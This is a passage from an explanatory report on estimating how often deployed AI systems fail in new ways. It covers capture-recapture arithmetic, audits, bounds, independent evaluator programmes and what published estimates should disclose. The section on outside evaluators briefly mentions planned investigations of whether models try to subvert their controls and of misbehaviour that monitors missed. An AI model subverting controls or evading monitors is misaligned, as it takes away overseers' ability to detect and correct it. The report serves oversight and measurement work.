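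The opposite error is probably more common with incident logs, because a conspicuous failure tends to appear on every list. Suppose there are 400 conspicuous incidents and 600 inconspicuous ones. The company logs 160 of the conspicuous incidents and 40 of the inconspicuous ones, and the complaints file contains 120 and 30. If the lists are independent within each group, 48 conspicuous and two inconspicuous incidents appear in both. The formula gives 200 × 150/50, or 600, instead of 1,000.

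Das and Kennedy address this by assuming independence only among cases with the same recorded characteristics, such as patients living in the same place. Here that gives exactly the right totals, since 160 × 120/48 is 400 and 40 × 30/2 is 600. But the estimate of 600 depends on two shared incidents, and with only one it would be 1,200. The company must also know which characteristics matter.

The estimate also depends on matching incidents correctly across logs. If staff failed to recognise ten of the 30 shared incidents as shared in the first example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Many public databases draw on the same news stories, which inflates their overlap and would lead the formula to overstate how complete they are.

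### Why a good fit does not help

In the first example, 30 incidents are on both lists, 170 only on the company's and 120 only in the complaints file. The number on neither is unknown. Define

D = (on both × on neither) / (only on first × only on second)

If the two lists are independent, D = 1 and the number of incidents on neither list is 170 × 120/30 = 680. For any other D, the number is 680 × D. The total number of incidents is therefore 660 if D is 0.5 and 3,720 if D is 5. All these models reproduce the three known counts exactly.

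Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues criticise the common practice of comparing models by how well they fit, because fit tests only what a model implies about the listed cases, while the value of D is an assumption about the unlisted ones.

A third list helps but requires its own assumption, because three lists produce seven observable combinations and a full model has eight parameters. The standard assumption is that D for the first two lists is the same among incidents on the third list as among incidents absent from it. Analysts can then calculate D for the incidents on the third list, where they see all four combinations, and apply it to the others.

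Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, show that a weaker assumption can be enough. For example, two lists need to be independent only among cases that share the same characteristics and that all the other lists missed. They apply their method to deaths in Peru's internal armed conflict of 1980–2000 and provide a sensitivity analysis of how the total changes when the assumption fails. A company could do a similar analysis by reporting its total for several values of D.

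A random audit is unusual because its design makes it independent of the other list. The company chooses the sessions at random, so logged and unlogged incidents are equally likely to be in the sample, and D equals 1. If the audit covers 1 million of 10 million sessions and finds 100 incidents, 20 of them logged, the formula gives 200 × 100/20, or 1,000.

Even with a correct total, the company doesn't know what kinds of failure the missing incidents were. If they occurred in the same proportions as the logged ones, the novel-failure rate is 10.4 per million, as in the earlier case of equal loss. Otherwise, the company needs to classify some of the missing incidents, which it can do in an audit.

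### Repeated review

Reviewers miss failures too, so an audit has its own detection probability. With one review per session, a low count could mean that failures are rare or that the reviewer overlooks most of them. A second, independent review of each session distinguishes between the two explanations.

Suppose N sessions contain a failure and each of two reviewers independently spots it with probability d. On average, both reviewers find Nd² of the failures and exactly one finds 2Nd(1 − d). If both find 36 and exactly one finds 48, the reviewers made 2 × 36 + 48 = 120 detections, of which 72 were confirmed by the other reviewer. The estimate of d is therefore 72/120, or 0.6, and the estimate of N is 36/0.6², or 100. Together the reviewers found 84 failures, so they missed an estimated 16.

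This calculation fails if some failures are much harder to spot than others. Suppose that, of 100 failures, 50 have a detection probability of 0.9 and 50 have a probability of 0.1. Then 41 would be found by both reviewers and 18 by exactly one. The same arithmetic gives d = 0.82 and an estimated total of about 61. With five or more reviewers, the two groups would be visible, because most of the failures found would be spotted either by nearly every reviewer or by only one or two. Models that group cases by detection probability, like the one by Turek and colleagues, use this pattern.

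A joint model combines such detection probabilities with a prior over infinitely many failure modes. The simple urn formulas no longer apply, so statisticians have to simulate the posterior. Bernaciak and Griffin developed a simulation method partly for this purpose, and report that it is orders of magnitude faster than the standard algorithm. The model still requires repeated reviews, and they can't reveal a failure that every reviewer would accept as correct behaviour.

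### Bounds on the novel-failure rate

A company that cannot justify a point estimate may still be able to justify a range. Manski's approach, which allows the unlogged incidents to be of any kind, gives a range for the novel-failure rate as well as for the missing mass.

If an audit establishes that the assistant fails 100 times per million sessions and the log catches 20 of those failures, the earlier bounds of 2.1% and 82% on the missing mass put the novel-failure rate between 2.1 and about 82 per million sessions. The table compares this range with others and adds the sampling error in the estimate from the log, which had a 95% interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

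| What the company knows or assumes | Novel failures per million sessions |
|---|---|
| The log alone | 1.3 or more, with no upper limit |
| Total failure rate is 100 per million | 1.3 to 83 |
| Average logging probability of absent modes is 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.6 to 31 |
| Audit of 1 million later sessions found ten novel failures | 4.8 to 18 |

Whether a wide range is useful depends on the decision. Suppose an insurer's policy pays at most $1,000 for each novel failure. Under the third row's assumption, claims would average at most $31,000 per million sessions, so a premium of $40,000 would cover them. If the insurer matches competitors who charge $25,000, it could make or lose money on average. An audit with the result in the last row would lower the limit to about $18,000, which a $25,000 premium would cover. The insurer can compare the cost of an audit with the cost of a wrong decision.

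A range that straddles the threshold is still a reason to collect more data or to limit access in the meantime. Using the midpoint would hide the uncertainty about which side of the threshold the true value is on. The third row also assumes that there are no silent failure modes. If the company has no basis for that assumption, it should use the second row or an audit.

For a public database, usually only the weak lower limit in the first row would be available, and even that requires knowing the exposure.

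### Outside evaluators

If the company has a reason to hide failures, outsiders need to know who chose the audit sample and who classified the results. Two leading AI developers began giving outside evaluators deeper access in late 2026, but neither arrangement was set up to estimate the rate of new kinds of failure.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic said it cannot publish all its safety information, since some could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but evaluators can examine it. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the team consists of six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in set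 categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this, despite promising editorial independence. A person familiar with earlier dealings said that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

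METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how large that overlap can be. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. An estimate of novel failures should need fewer redactions, because readers can check most of the arithmetic from counts and rates without incident descriptions.

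OpenAI's programme began a month later and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate, among other things, whether models try to subvert their controls during internal use.

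Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Removing unfavourable findings would censor the data a second time. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

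METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to an audit. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. It will have access to records of the model's actions and the monitoring, and will set its own priorities within the agreed scope. A targeted search like this could reveal silent failure modes, but only a random sample would show how common they are. The results would also cover only one training run, not ordinary customers' sessions.

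### Confidential reporting

Employees and users may know about failures that no monitor has flagged. In aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected such knowledge since 1975. Wei and Heim describe it as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The US aviation regulator handed the system to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use a report to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports and has revealed safety information that was unavailable elsewhere.

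This is good evidence that confidential reporting can reveal hazards, but it doesn't show that voluntary reports produce valid rates. Nobody can calculate a logging probability from 2 million reports without knowing how many incidents went unreported. Capture-recapture also requires matching reports with another log, which is harder once identifying details are removed. A company could still check whether confidential reports describe failure modes absent from its own log.

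The model has also failed to transfer to another industry. A similar system for US railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

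Legal protection for incident reports might help. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, so a system that accepts reports of near misses could collect far more data than one limited to injuries.

### What a published estimate should state

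In guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI argues that the most useful reports specify the claim that an evaluation was designed to address. For novel failures, that means saying whether the estimate is a share of incidents, a number of new failure modes or a rate per session. Readers also need enough information to repeat the calculation and judge its assumptions:

- **Counts:** the number of incidents and failure modes, and how many modes occurred once, twice, three times and so on.
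- **Exposure:** the number of sessions, the dates, the versions of the system and the kinds of user.
- **Categories:** the rule for opening a new failure mode, who applied it, and whether they settled it before seeing the log.
- **Entry to the log:** severity thresholds, typical delays, and the treatment of duplicates and unconfirmed reports.
- **Logging probabilities:** how the company measured them, and what it assumes about unfamiliar and silent failure modes.
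- **Model:** the prior, the values of α and θ or the method of fitting them, and the results from Good-Turing and at least one other prior.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval, with a statement of which sources of error it includes.
- **Control of the data:** who could add, delete or relabel entries, who checked them, and what the company withheld from publication.
- **A forecast:** how many new failure modes the company expects over a stated number of further sessions, so that others can compare the prediction with what happens.
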